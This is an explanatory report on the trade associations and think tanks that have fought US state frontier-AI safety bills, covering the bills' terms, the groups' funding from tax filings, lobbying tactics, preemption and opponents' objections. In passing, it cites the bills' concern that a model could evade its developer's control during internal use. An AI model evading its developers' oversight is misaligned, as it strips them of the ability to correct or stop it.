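# Think tanks and trade groups that opposed state AI safety bills in the United States

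## The state bills, the groups that opposed them, and how a state bill is fought

Since 2024, lawmakers in several US states have proposed bills that would require the companies building the most powerful AI systems to plan for and disclose the severe harms those systems might cause. The same trade associations and free-market think tanks have repeatedly opposed these bills. The trade associations represent technology companies, which fund them, and the think tanks favor limited government. Between them, these groups testify in state capitals, write to governors, buy advertising and draft alternative bills, and several have pressed Congress to override state AI laws.

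In this report, state AI safety bills are bills that put duties on frontier developers, the companies that train AI models using very large amounts of computing power (frontier models). Most of the bills set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. The bills address catastrophic risk, which the California, New York and Illinois laws now define in almost the same words as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

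### What the bills asked for

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, was the first of these bills and the most demanding. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or comparably grave harm. The governor vetoed it.

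SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the same idea. SB 53 requires large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

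New York's RAISE Act exists in two versions, and commentary often confuses them. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which legislators passed in June 2025, barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which replaced it in 2026, follows California's framework model and sets fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. It keeps a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, much shorter than California's.

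Illinois came next with SB 315, signed in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as close to the California and New York laws, with one large addition, a requirement that an independent auditor check every year whether the developer has complied.

| Bill | Developers with the fullest duties | Bars release of a model posing unreasonable risk | Yearly outside audit |
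|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Trained a model using over 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Yes | Yes, from 2026 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in total computing costs | Yes | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Same as SB 53 | No | No |
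| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Same as SB 53 | No | Yes, from 2028 |

The third column matters most for judging the opposition. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would have held developers responsible for whether their models were safe enough to release. The laws since enacted mostly hold them responsible for publishing a plan and following it, so a strong objection to SB 1047 may be a weak objection to SB 53. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the Illinois bill, told Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, that a company could pass its audit and still release something risky, because the auditor checks only whether the company did what it had promised.

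Other state AI bills have quite different aims. The best known, which several of the same groups also fought, is the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It required "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination when an AI system plays a substantial part in a consequential decision, such as hiring or lending. It covered businesses that use such systems as well as those that build them, so it reached far more companies than any frontier bill. The act never took full effect. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a law centered on transparency and consumer rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A group's record on the Colorado act is therefore little evidence of its view of catastrophic risk, although lobbyists and journalists often count all these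 measures together as "state AI laws".

### Trade associations and think tanks

The groups fall into two legal types. A trade association usually registers under section 501(c)(6) of the federal tax code. Its member companies pay dues, and it advances their common business interests. It can lobby without limit for those interests, but members cannot deduct the share of their dues that pays for lobbying.

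A think tank publishes research and policy advice. It is usually a charity under section 501(c)(3), which lets donors deduct their gifts. In return, it may not campaign for or against candidates, and by default lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of its activities. Most charities can instead choose a dollar limit on lobbying, set at 20% of the first $500,000 they spend on their mission each year plus smaller percentages of spending above that. The limit reaches its maximum of $1 million when that spending is about $17 million.

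Much of what a think tank does about a bill does not count as lobbying, so these limits do not restrict it. A charity may publish an analysis that concludes a bill is harmful, provided it sets out the facts fully and fairly and does not directly urge readers to act. Its testimony also does not count toward the limit if a legislative committee has made a written request for its advice. A think tank scholar and a trade association lobbyist can therefore make the same case at the same hearing under different rules.

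A trade association answers to its members and would lose their dues if it repeatedly ignored them. A think tank answers to a board and to donors, who may be companies, foundations or individuals, and it relies on a reputation for independent judgment. Finding out how much their funding differs in practice would require checking their accounts.

### The groups

**NetChoice** began in June 2001 as a lobby for online commerce. eBay and Orbitz were among the companies behind it, according to Cox (2001), *E-Commerce Lobby Formed*, and much of its early work concerned barriers to online selling. NetChoice's *About Us* states its mission as making the internet "safe for free enterprise and free expression", and its politics are broadly libertarian. Its president, Steve DelBianco, has testified at more than 100 state legislative hearings, according to his NetChoice biography, *Steve DelBianco*.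 NetChoice stands out for its litigation. It runs its own litigation center and has persuaded courts to block many state social media laws, so it may sue to block a law it failed to stop in the legislature.

The **Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA)** has joined NetChoice in some of those cases, including challenges to Florida's and Texas's laws on content moderation. CCIA, led by Matthew Schruers, is more than 50 years old, much older than NetChoice, and says it promotes open markets, open systems and open networks. It has a state policy center and tracks AI bills across the country. According to its *State Legislation* page, virtually every state had a bill to regulate AI in 2025.

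**TechNet**, founded in 1997, is a bipartisan network of technology chief executives and senior managers. Pluribus News' *How Big Tech leverages its influence in statehouses* put its membership at nearly 90 companies, from startups to the largest firms, and called its 50-state lobbying program unparalleled. David Edmonson has run that program.

The **Consumer Technology Association (CTA)** traces its history to a 1924 radio manufacturers' group and now owns CES, the annual electronics trade show in Las Vegas. Gary Shapiro led it from 1991, as Broadband Breakfast's *CTA Names Kinsey Fabrizio CEO as Gary Shapiro Shifts to Executive Chair* (2026) reported. Kinsey Fabrizio became chief executive in May 2026 and Shapiro stayed on as executive chair, under a succession plan that the Consumer Technology Association (2026) announced in February. CTA supports federal action on AI, and in the statement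 *A Single Federal Standard Is Essential for America’s AI Leadership*, Shapiro called for one national rule to replace state and local ones.

**Chamber of Progress** makes the tech industry's case to Democrats. Adam Kovacevich, a former head of policy at Google, founded it in 2020 and launched it publicly in March 2021. The Axios article *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* listed Amazon, Google, Facebook and Uber among the first corporate partners. Kovacevich told Pluribus News that his group, like others, spends much of its time "fighting adverse bills", but with arguments that progressives are more likely to accept. It might argue that a delivery tax is regressive, or that a social media rule could hurt marginalized communities.

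The **R Street Institute** is a think tank set up in 2012 by staff from the Heartland Institute, a conservative research group. Eli Lehrer is its president, and Adam Thierer is its most prominent writer on AI. R Street describes itself as classically liberal and says it believes in free markets and "limited, effective government". In its 2025 impact report, it says it has staff permanently stationed in state capitals who testify, help get bills introduced and build coalitions "to advance and defeat bills". It also credits its scholars with originating the idea of an AI moratorium, a proposal to bar states from enforcing AI laws for a fixed number of years.

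The **Abundance Institute** is a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies and the culture and policies it thinks they need. Neil Chilson, its head of AI policy, regularly testifies before Congress. In *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, his written testimony to a House subcommittee, Chilson (2025) argued that AI markets were highly competitive and that overregulation was the main threat to them, because compliance costs burden small and new firms most.

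Six other organizations appear less often:

- TechFreedom is a Washington think tank on technology law with libertarian leanings.
- Engine is a nonprofit that does research and advocacy on behalf of startups.
- The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) is a trade association for software, data and publishing companies.
- BSA, the Business Software Alliance, represents companies that sell software to other businesses.
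- The US Chamber of Commerce is the country's largest general business lobby, with members far beyond technology.
- The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) brings together mostly conservative state legislators and private-sector members to write model legislation, meaning bill text for use in many states. NetChoice's DelBianco sits on its Private Enterprise Board.

The trade associations' membership lists overlap, so a large company can pay several of them to argue against one bill. Schruers described the arrangement to Pluribus News as "a bit of zone defense" and said there was more work than any one group could handle. Katie Paul of the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, was more critical, saying the groups are "rowing in the same direction" whatever their partisan branding. Edmonson used almost the same image approvingly, but added that each group has its own priorities.

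Some of the groups answer such criticism by pointing to how they set policy. Chamber of Progress's corporate partners have neither a vote nor a veto, according to its profile in the National Law Review, and NetChoice also says that its members do not vote on its positions. This allows a group to take a position that one of its funders dislikes. But it is weaker evidence of independence than it sounds, because DelBianco's biography says he works with NetChoice members "to set and execute the NetChoice agenda", and a company that dislikes the agenda can stop paying.

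### How a state bill is fought

In most states, a committee holds a hearing on a bill and may amend it, the full chamber votes, the other chamber repeats the process, and the governor signs or vetoes the result. Colorado's 2024 act passed both chambers in four weeks, according to the state's official log. The bill entered the Senate on April 10. Two weeks later the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by three votes to two, so a single switched vote would have held it there. The Senate postponed the floor debate three times before passing the bill on May 3. The House amended it and passed it by 41 to 22 on May 8, and the Senate accepted the House's changes that same day, the last of the session. The governor signed it on May 17.

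Outside groups can act at each of these points, and also before the first and after the last.

A group that opposes a bill can draft an alternative for lawmakers to pass instead. According to Pluribus News, industry lobbyists helped write an alternative to the broad data privacy law California passed in 2018, and more than a dozen states later passed versions of it.

The **committee hearing** is the main chance to testify and to submit coalition letters, which several organizations sign together. Committee staff often write an analysis for members beforehand, such as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), prepared for SB 1047's hearing on April 2, 2024. In Illinois, TechNet's representative Ninia Linero told a committee in May 2026 that the audit rule would force private firms to make "highly subjective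 determinations" without national standards to guide them, but the rule stayed in the bill.

Opponents can use amendments to weaken a bill instead of defeating it. Josh Lowenthal, a California assemblymember, proposed fines of up to $1 million for social media companies that harm children. Senate amendments cut the maximum to $250,000 and made the legal test harder to meet, and Lowenthal shelved the bill himself because he thought it had become too weak. Such a bill never loses a floor vote, which is one reason vote counts understate the effect of lobbying.

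Before a floor vote, groups lobby the whole chamber through letters, calls and sometimes advertising in members' districts. Timing matters as much as persuasion because sessions end on fixed dates. Colorado's bill would have died if it had been delayed one more day.

Once a bill passes the legislature, its opponents need to persuade only the governor and a few aides. The California Legislature passed SB 1047 on August 29, 2024, and opponents then had about a month to ask for a veto before the governor had to decide. Legislatures can override vetoes, but California's has not done so in more than four decades. In New York, opponents can also seek changes at this stage, because the governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators later pass a "chapter amendment" rewriting it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, legislators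 passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, and the rewritten version became law in March 2026. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

**After enactment.** A group can sue, as NetChoice does, or lobby to change the law before it takes effect.

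The sequence favors opponents because a bill has to pass every stage, and they need to stop it at only one. Delaying it may be enough. This also makes it hard to say how much a given group achieved. Many bills fail with little organized opposition, so a group that testified against a failed bill did not necessarily cause the failure.

### Preemption

Opponents who lose in the states can still turn to Congress. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a whole subject. Lawyers call this preemption.

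Federal preemption comes in two main forms. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum and leaves states free to go further. Under the federal minimum wage, for example, no state can let covered employers pay less than the federal rate, but many require more. Ceiling preemption bars states from going further. Federal law on nutrition labels, for instance, stops states from requiring labels that differ from the national format on most packaged food. A federal AI law with a floor would leave Illinois's audit requirement in place, whereas one with a ceiling could override it, even if the federal law required no audits itself. When a group calls for "a single national standard", it nearly always means a ceiling. A moratorium goes further, since it can block state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

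The state laws already let some federal rules replace their own. Under SB 53, California's emergency services office may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's, provided the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. New York has a similar clause but still requires copies of the reports. The version of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate passed, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, let a federal rule replace the state's only if the federal rule also required independent audits. In each case the state decides whether the federal rule is good enough, and ceiling preemption would remove that power.

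## Who pays for these groups, and what the money shows

The trade associations' members include the largest technology companies, but how much each pays is mostly secret. The think tanks' funding is more mixed. R Street gets large grants from foundations, many of them for work on energy, prisons or elections, whereas TechFreedom got a quarter of its 2024 income from NetChoice. The funding better explains how the groups can afford to work in so many states than why they oppose AI safety bills.

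Most of what outsiders know about these groups' finances comes from Form 990, the annual tax return that most US nonprofits must make public. It lists a group's revenue, spending and grants to others, but generally not the names of its donors. The revenue figures below are in millions of dollars. They come from the ProPublica pages *Netchoice*, *Chamber Of Progress*, *R Street Institute* and *Techfreedom*, except for NetChoice's 2024 figure, which comes from a copy of its return on the nonprofit data site Siviq.

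| Year | NetChoice | Chamber of Progress | R Street | TechFreedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 | – | 8.4 | 1.1 |
| 2018 | 1.5 | – | 10.6 | 0.7 |
| 2019 | 2.2 | – | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| 2020 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| 2021 | 14.6 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 1.3 |
| 2022 | 34.1 | 29.9 | 13.4 | 1.6 |
| 2023 | 15.3 | 8.7 | 11.0 | 1.7 |
| 2024 | 22.6 | 9.7 | 15.1 | 1.5 |

NetChoice took in about twenty times as much money in 2022 as in 2017. Its revenue and Chamber of Progress's both peaked in 2022, two years before SB 1047, so state AI safety bills cannot explain their rise. A more likely cause is the antitrust bills aimed at the largest platforms, which Congress was considering at the time. Pluribus News also reported that the Internet Association, a once powerful industry lobby, collapsed in 2021, and some of its members' dues may have gone to the surviving groups.

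### NetChoice

NetChoice names many of its members but does not name its donors on its tax return. In the *Cleland Declaration* (2026), filed in a case over a California social media law, its general counsel listed Amazon, Google, Meta, Netflix, Snap, Airbnb and PayPal, among others. Issue One, which campaigns for disclosure of political money, also lists X as a member in *New tax documents detail how Big Tech underwrites advocacy efforts*. Only a few of these companies train frontier models. Etsy and Lyft, which are also members, would have no duties under a law like SB 53.

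In one part of its 2024 tax return, NetChoice reported $2.8 million in membership dues and $19.4 million in other contributions. In another part, it counted the whole $22.2 million as dues and assessments. The $22.2 million probably includes extra payments from members on top of their regular dues, so the first breakdown doesn't show that most of the money came from outside the membership.

NetChoice spent $21.5 million that year and had 12 employees. It paid $6.4 million to outside lobbyists and $5.9 million to lawyers, together 57% of its spending. Its largest contractor was Plus Communications, which received $3.8 million for lobbying. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that also publishes summaries of state AI laws, received $1.1 million. R Street spent about 69% of its budget on salaries. The difference fits their roles, since a trade association like NetChoice hires advocates and a think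 tank like R Street mostly employs its own researchers.

None of these figures separates AI from other subjects. NetChoice was also suing several states over social media laws in 2024, so AI may have accounted for a small part of its legal budget. AI's share of its lobbying budget is unknown.

NetChoice also makes grants to other groups. It listed 30 in 2024, worth about $2.4 million, and described each as "general support". The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, received $125,000, and ALEC received $30,000. Ten grants, totaling $323,000, went to think tanks focused on a single state or region, including the James Madison Institute in Florida ($90,000), the Pelican Institute in Louisiana ($65,000) and the Frontier Institute in Montana ($15,000). A state legislator who hears the same argument from NetChoice and a local think tank may not know that NetChoice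 has funded the think tank. But general support comes with no stated task, and the grants alone do not show that any recipient worked on AI in return.

NetChoice's largest grant, $580,000, went to Patriot Voices, a group that former senator Rick Santorum and his wife Karen founded in 2012. Issue One compared the two organizations' returns and found that NetChoice had supplied more than 75% of the money Patriot Voices raised in the year of the grant. Both organizations opposed the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill that the Senate passed by 91 votes to 3. NetChoice also supplied all of the $210,000 that the Stop Child Predators Coalition raised in 2023. Michael Beckel, Issue One's senior research director, argued that such funding "helps create an echo chamber". These cases concern children's safety online, but they show that NetChoice sometimes provides most of the income of a group whose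 name doesn't indicate the connection.

NetChoice gave TechFreedom $365,000 in 2024, a quarter of TechFreedom's revenue. TechFreedom could not easily have done without the grant, since it ran a deficit that year and ended it with net assets of about $103,000, enough for roughly three weeks of spending. Both organizations signed the 2024 letter asking California's governor to veto SB 1047, along with R Street, Chamber of Progress and Engine, according to an Axios report excerpted in R Street Institute's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California’s AI safety bill*. TechFreedom might have signed without the money, given its libertarian outlook. But because NetChoice funds TechFreedom, their two signatures are weaker evidence of broad opposition than signatures from two unconnected groups would be.

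### Chamber of Progress

In August 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* listed Google, Apple, Amazon and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among the members of Chamber of Progress. Andreessen Horowitz also backs its own campaign group, the American Innovators Network. Chamber of Progress had revenue of $9.7 million in 2024 and recorded 98% of it as "program services", a heading that usually covers fees for an organization's work. NetChoice recorded nearly all of its income as contributions. Companies fund both groups, so the income headings on their tax returns are a poor guide to who is paying.

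Very little of Chamber of Progress's income can be traced to a named source. Impala, a nonprofit data service, identifies one grantmaker, the Advanced Technology Alliance of Sausalito, California, which gave $1.6 million, or about 3% of the group's funding. Chamber of Progress's giving is small and fits its aim of persuading Democrats. According to GrantExec, the group gave $55,000 to the Democratic Legislative Campaign Committee and $30,000 to the Democratic Governors Association in 2023.

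Chamber of Progress gives its corporate partners no vote or veto, and it says in its National Law Review profile that it sticks to its principles "even when our partners disagree". Its accounts partly support both sides of the dispute over its independence. Revenue fell by 71% between 2022 and 2023, and a group whose income can drop that quickly has good reason to keep its partners happy. But it had net assets of $14 million at the end of 2024, enough for about 20 months of spending, so it could afford to lose a large partner over a disagreement.

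Chamber of Progress may already have lost Meta as a partner. Facebook was among the group's first partners in 2021, but Meta, Facebook's parent company, did not include the group in its list of organizations it worked with in 2025. Meta calls that list "representative", so the omission does not prove that Meta left, and neither side has tied the omission to a policy dispute.

### R Street

R Street's revenue rose from less than $800,000 in 2012, its first year, to $15.1 million in 2024. Contributions made up about 99% of it. Several of the largest known donors are foundations that give to many causes. Grantable's *R Street Institute*, a profile that the company Grantable compiled from grantmakers' tax returns, includes these totals:

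| Donor | Total | Years |
|---|---|---|
| William and Flora Hewlett Foundation | $7.1 million | 2020–2024 |
| Knight Foundation | $2.1 million | 2020–2024 |
| United States Energy Foundation | $1.9 million | 2020–2024 |
| MacArthur Foundation | $1.3 million | 2020–2024 |
| Charles Koch Institute | $935,000 | 2020–2022 |
| Consumer Technology Association | $18,743 | 2024 |

Funders gave much of this money for work that had little to do with AI. MacArthur's 2024 grant was for work on the overuse of jails, and the Energy Foundation's was for clean energy. Knight gave $800,000 in 2024 for technology policy research on the quality of online information. The Carnegie Corporation, which is not among the largest donors listed by Grantable, made a general support grant in June 2025. Carnegie Corporation's *R Street Institute* (2025) describes the grant mainly in terms of election reform, with some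 attention to AI's role in elections.

The Hewlett Foundation's *R Street Institute* (2024) records a two-year grant of $1.25 million for "general operating support", awarded in March 2024. R Street can spend this money on anything within its mission, including its work against state AI bills, whether or not Hewlett shares its views on them.

R Street's foundation donors make it hard to describe the group as simply a technology industry front, but they account for only part of its income. Grantable found $28.3 million in grants to R Street from 58 grantmakers between 2018 and 2025, and R Street took in about $84 million between 2018 and 2024. Roughly two thirds of its money therefore came from individuals, companies, or grants that Grantable did not capture. Companies do not file Form 990, so a direct gift from Google or Meta would not appear in a database like Grantable's.

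R Street has sought corporate money. Chamber of Progress' staff biography *Brett Fleming* says that Fleming, before joining the group, led efforts at R Street "to expand corporate support to its technology and cybersecurity programs." It names no companies or amounts. Grantable's data for 2024 include gifts to R Street from the Consumer Technology Association and the United States Telecom Association, which together came to about 0.2% of R Street's revenue.

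The R Street Institute takes no government funding "to maintain its independence", according to its *About R Street* page. By that reasoning, a company's gift could also threaten R Street's independence when it writes about that company's industry. The page links to R Street's tax returns and invites donations but names no donors, so outsiders cannot check how much the technology program depends on company money.

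### The Abundance Institute and the Koch network

Less is on record about the Abundance Institute's funding. LittleSis, an activist database of ties between powerful people and organizations, calls the Institute "Koch-backed" in its entry *Neil Chilson*. The term refers to the funding network around the industrialist Charles Koch. Chilson, the Institute's head of AI policy, previously held a position at Stand Together Trust, one of that network's grantmakers. Stand Together Trust's *Center for Democracy and Technology* says the Trust used to be called the Charles Koch Institute, so it is also a past donor to R Street.

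Meta's 2025 list includes the Abundance Institute under "third-party groups". Meta says it works with such groups and sometimes supports their events, so being listed suggests a relationship but does not prove a donation. Neither Meta nor LittleSis gives an amount, and it is unknown how much the Institute depends on either source. Its tax return would not settle this, because a charity can withhold donors' names from the public copy. Chilson's career strongly suggests that the Institute and the Koch network share an outlook, but it is weak evidence of how much money now passes between them.

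Koch funders also have a commercial interest in AI. Truthdig's *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show* reports that the real estate arm of Koch Inc., the family's company, builds data centers, and that the company has invested in cloud computing. Americans for Prosperity, the network's main political group, told federal officials in March 2025 that the more than 800 state AI proposals were "couched in fear of the technology". The network has long favored limited government, which could by itself explain its opposition to AI regulation, though someone in the network who opposes regulation on principle could also profit from its defeat.

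Some state think tanks have received money from both the Koch network and the technology industry. *Koch Network* (2026), by Consumer Watchdog, a consumer group critical of these organizations, lists the Frontier Institute, the Pelican Institute and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance among the groups that Koch-linked donors fund. All three also received grants from NetChoice in 2024.

### Overlapping memberships

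Meta is the clearest example of a company that supports many of these groups at once, because it publishes a list of them. In 2025 it belonged to NetChoice, TechNet, CCIA, CTA and the US Chamber of Commerce, as well as dozens of state and local chambers. Its third-party groups included Engine, SIIA and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Unlike R Street, ITIF publishes a list of its own supporters.

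*Big Tech opposition to KOSA* (2024), a dossier by the critic Tech Oversight Project, lists Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta among TechNet's members in January 2022. CTA also earns income from the CES trade show, so it may depend less on any one member's dues than a group like NetChoice does.

Eleven organizations on Meta's list, including the American Enterprise Institute, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, also received 2024 grants from NetChoice. Meta may therefore support some think tanks both directly and through its payments to NetChoice.

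But its list is also very broad, and includes the National Consumers League and two digital rights groups that often call for stricter rules on technology companies, Access Now and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Tech Transparency Project's *Find Out Which Groups Get Big Tech Funding* (2021) found the same breadth in a database of disclosures by Google, Facebook and Amazon. The three companies had named at least 771 organizations since 2015, including conservative and liberal groups, music organizations and downtown associations. All three had funded 58 of them. Receiving some technology money is therefore weak evidence of a group's view of an AI bill. The share of its budget that comes from technology companies is more informative, but outsiders can rarely work that out.

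### What a Form 990 leaves out

Trade associations and social welfare groups generally do not have to disclose their donors' names, as ProPublica's *Contributions to Top Dark Money Spenders* explains. Researchers instead look for the payment on the donor's tax return. Issue One could identify NetChoice as Patriot Voices' main funder because NetChoice is also a nonprofit and has to list its grants. This method does not work when the donor is a company or an individual.

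A trade association can also keep a payment off its list of grants by treating it as a contract for services, which lets the recipient remain anonymous and gives the association more control over how the money is used. The Intercept's *Business Group Spending on Lobbying in Washington* (2019) described this practice at AHIP, the trade association for health insurers. Tax experts told The Intercept that it was legal. There is no evidence that any of the technology groups funded think tanks this way, but a short list of grants does not rule it out.

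Returns also contain mistakes. On the summary page of its 2024 return, NetChoice reported paying no grants, but it itemized 30 on a later schedule. It may have recorded them as "sponsorship", which totaled $2.6 million. NetChoice also reported that no independent accountant had audited its accounts.

The latest figures here are for 2024, so they cover the year of SB 1047 but not the 2025 fights over SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the 2026 fight over the Illinois bill, or most of the campaign for federal preemption. If companies paid more to fight those bills, the increase would appear only on later returns.

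Companies' own disclosures fill some of the gaps, but they can be incomplete or out of date. Meta's list has no amounts. The Tech Transparency Project warned that its database might miss some funding because it relied on what companies had chosen to disclose. The Future of Music Coalition told the project that Google had kept naming it as a recipient after the funding stopped in 2016.

### Does the money explain the positions?

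Critics claim that funders shape what a group believes or is willing to publish. They also make a separate claim, easily confused with the first, that funders choose groups that already agree with them and help those groups reach more lawmakers.

The Tech Transparency Project's best example of direct influence is New America, a left-leaning think tank in Washington. New America forced out a prominent critic of Google after a reported complaint from Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company and a major donor. If the report is right, a donor's complaint affected who could work there, which matters more than any rule about voting on positions. No similar case involving AI bills has come to light at R Street or the Abundance Institute, though such pressure would usually be private.

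Lawmakers have noticed that companies often leave lobbying to other groups. Maggie O'Neil, a Maine legislator whose privacy bill failed, told Pluribus News that she very rarely heard directly from Facebook, Google or Amazon, and that groups lobbied "on their behalf" instead. This spares a company the publicity of opposing a popular bill and makes the opposition look wider than it would if each company spoke once for itself.

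The groups reply that their positions come from principle. R Street's record supports this. It has promoted free markets and limited government since its founding, when its budget was tiny and no one was proposing frontier AI laws. Opposing new state duties on AI developers, such as those in SB 1047, follows from that mission. NetChoice has a similar defense, because it promoted light regulation of online business for years on a budget of under $2 million before its revenue jumped.

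This defense works better against the first claim than the second. NetChoice's views may not have changed between 2017 and 2024, but by 2024 it was spending nearly four times its 2017 revenue on outside lobbyists alone. People with the opposite view of AI regulation may be just as sincere, but lawmakers will hear less from them if they lack comparable funding. The Tech Transparency Project calls the Mercatus Center's preference for less government intervention "appealing" to the largest technology companies, which could explain why they would give even if their money changed no one's mind.

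Trade associations sometimes take positions that conflict with a member's own, so they do not simply take orders from each member. Snap and X endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act, while NetChoice, to which both belonged, called it "deficient". On AI, X's owner, Elon Musk, publicly supported SB 1047, and NetChoice asked the governor to veto it. Musk was speaking for himself, so his support is weaker evidence of a split between company and association.

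Accountable Tech's *Interested Parties Memorandum* (2024), from a group that campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies, argues that companies endorse popular laws in public while funding the effort to block them. On this view, a company gets credit for supporting a bill and still benefits if its trade association defeats it. The split between a company and its association could also have a more innocent explanation. NetChoice says its members do not vote on its positions, and larger members may have wanted the bill stopped. The company's later conduct is stronger evidence of where it stands. A member that seriously objected could resign or ask the association to stop, and one that keeps paying is at least willing to tolerate the result.

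Lynette Spillman, a sociologist who has written a book on trade associations, told Pluribus News that there is no "knock-down evidence" that they directly improve their members' profits. She thinks large companies join many of them as "a sort of insurance policy", since membership is relatively cheap. That would explain why Meta belongs to so many groups with different politics. It also means that membership is weak evidence of how much a company cares about any particular AI bill.

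## Objections to what the safety bills require

Opponents have raised seven main objections to the content of state AI safety bills. The claim that the bills burden startups most is the weakest, because the heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The best supported objection is that Illinois requires yearly audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" that did not clearly exist for frontier models when the bill passed. NetChoice argues that forcing developers to publish safety plans violates the First Amendment. Recent court rulings give that argument some support, but they dealt with laws about online content, not weapons or cyberattacks.

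### Speculative risks

Some opponents think lawmakers should wait for evidence before regulating, because the bills address disasters with no clear precedent. They argue that compliance costs begin immediately, while the benefits depend on scenarios whose probability nobody can estimate. They also argue that rules based on imagined failures may not prevent the failures that actually happen.

When the governor signed SB 315, Daniel Didech, its sponsor in the Illinois House, said the harms were not theoretical. Dougherty reported that Didech cited an "AI-inspired mass shooting" and the use of AI to attack a municipal water utility. Didech gave no figures to suggest that either incident came near the law's threshold for catastrophic risk.

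Developers' own tests are better evidence. According to Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, Scott Wisor of Secure AI testified that three leading AI companies had found their models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon. Companies have little reason to invent a finding that could lead to regulation. But a test of what a model can do doesn't show how often someone with harmful intent would succeed with its help.

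Didech also alluded to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had called too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public. By the time he spoke, Anthropic had released another model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Skeptics could conclude that the danger was manageable, but the bills' sponsors could reply that this was because Anthropic looked for the danger and added protections, the kind of work the bills require developers to plan and disclose.

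The objection matters more for some bills than for others. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act could have blocked a release because of a disputed forecast, which might have cost a developer a great deal. Publishing a plan costs much less, and incident reports would supply some of the evidence that skeptics find missing. SB 315 also excludes some of the weaker cases, since its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information already available elsewhere in similar form and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

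### Harmful uses and the models behind them

Many opponents want the law to punish harmful uses of AI models rather than regulate their development, because the same model can help one person write a school essay and another write a fraudulent email. They also argue that a developer cannot foresee everything people will do with its product.

The AI Alliance (2025), a coalition that IBM and Meta launched in 2023 to promote open-source AI, argued in a letter to New York's legislative leaders that the first RAISE Act would force developers "to forecast the future and bear the risks taken by other actors". The argument is strongest for open models, which anyone can download and modify. After releasing one, a developer cannot watch for misuse or cut off a user the way a company that runs its own chatbot can.

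The first version of New York's bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so they had to consider how other people might misuse it. A developer's responsibility for misuse depended partly on whether the developer could reasonably have foreseen and prevented it. The AI Alliance called these concepts untested. That is true for AI models, but courts have long used foreseeability in negligence cases to decide when one party is liable for harm that another directly caused.

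This objection applies much less to the enacted laws. Under SB 315, a large developer can be penalized for failing to publish a required document, skipping the audit, failing to report an incident, making a misleading statement about its safety work, or breaking its own safety framework. A criminal's misuse of the model is not by itself a violation.

NetChoice (2026) made a subtler version of the argument in testimony on March 23, 2026, against a similar Tennessee bill, SB 2171. It warned that a published safety plan could become evidence in an ordinary negligence suit. A plaintiff could use the plan to show what the company knew and what it had promised to prevent. The same could happen under Illinois's law, which gives private citizens no new right to sue but leaves their existing rights intact. The size of this risk is hard to judge, since a developer that followed a sensible plan could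 also use it in its own defense.

A law limited to harmful uses would have gaps too. Thieves might steal a model before anyone outside the company had used it, or the model might evade its developer's control during internal work. SB 315 covers both possibilities and requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. Punishing the user is also a poor remedy for a mass killing, because punishment would not undo the deaths and the prospect of it might not deter the killer. The case for concentrating on the user is stronger for more ordinary harms, such as fraud.

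### Computing power as a measure of danger

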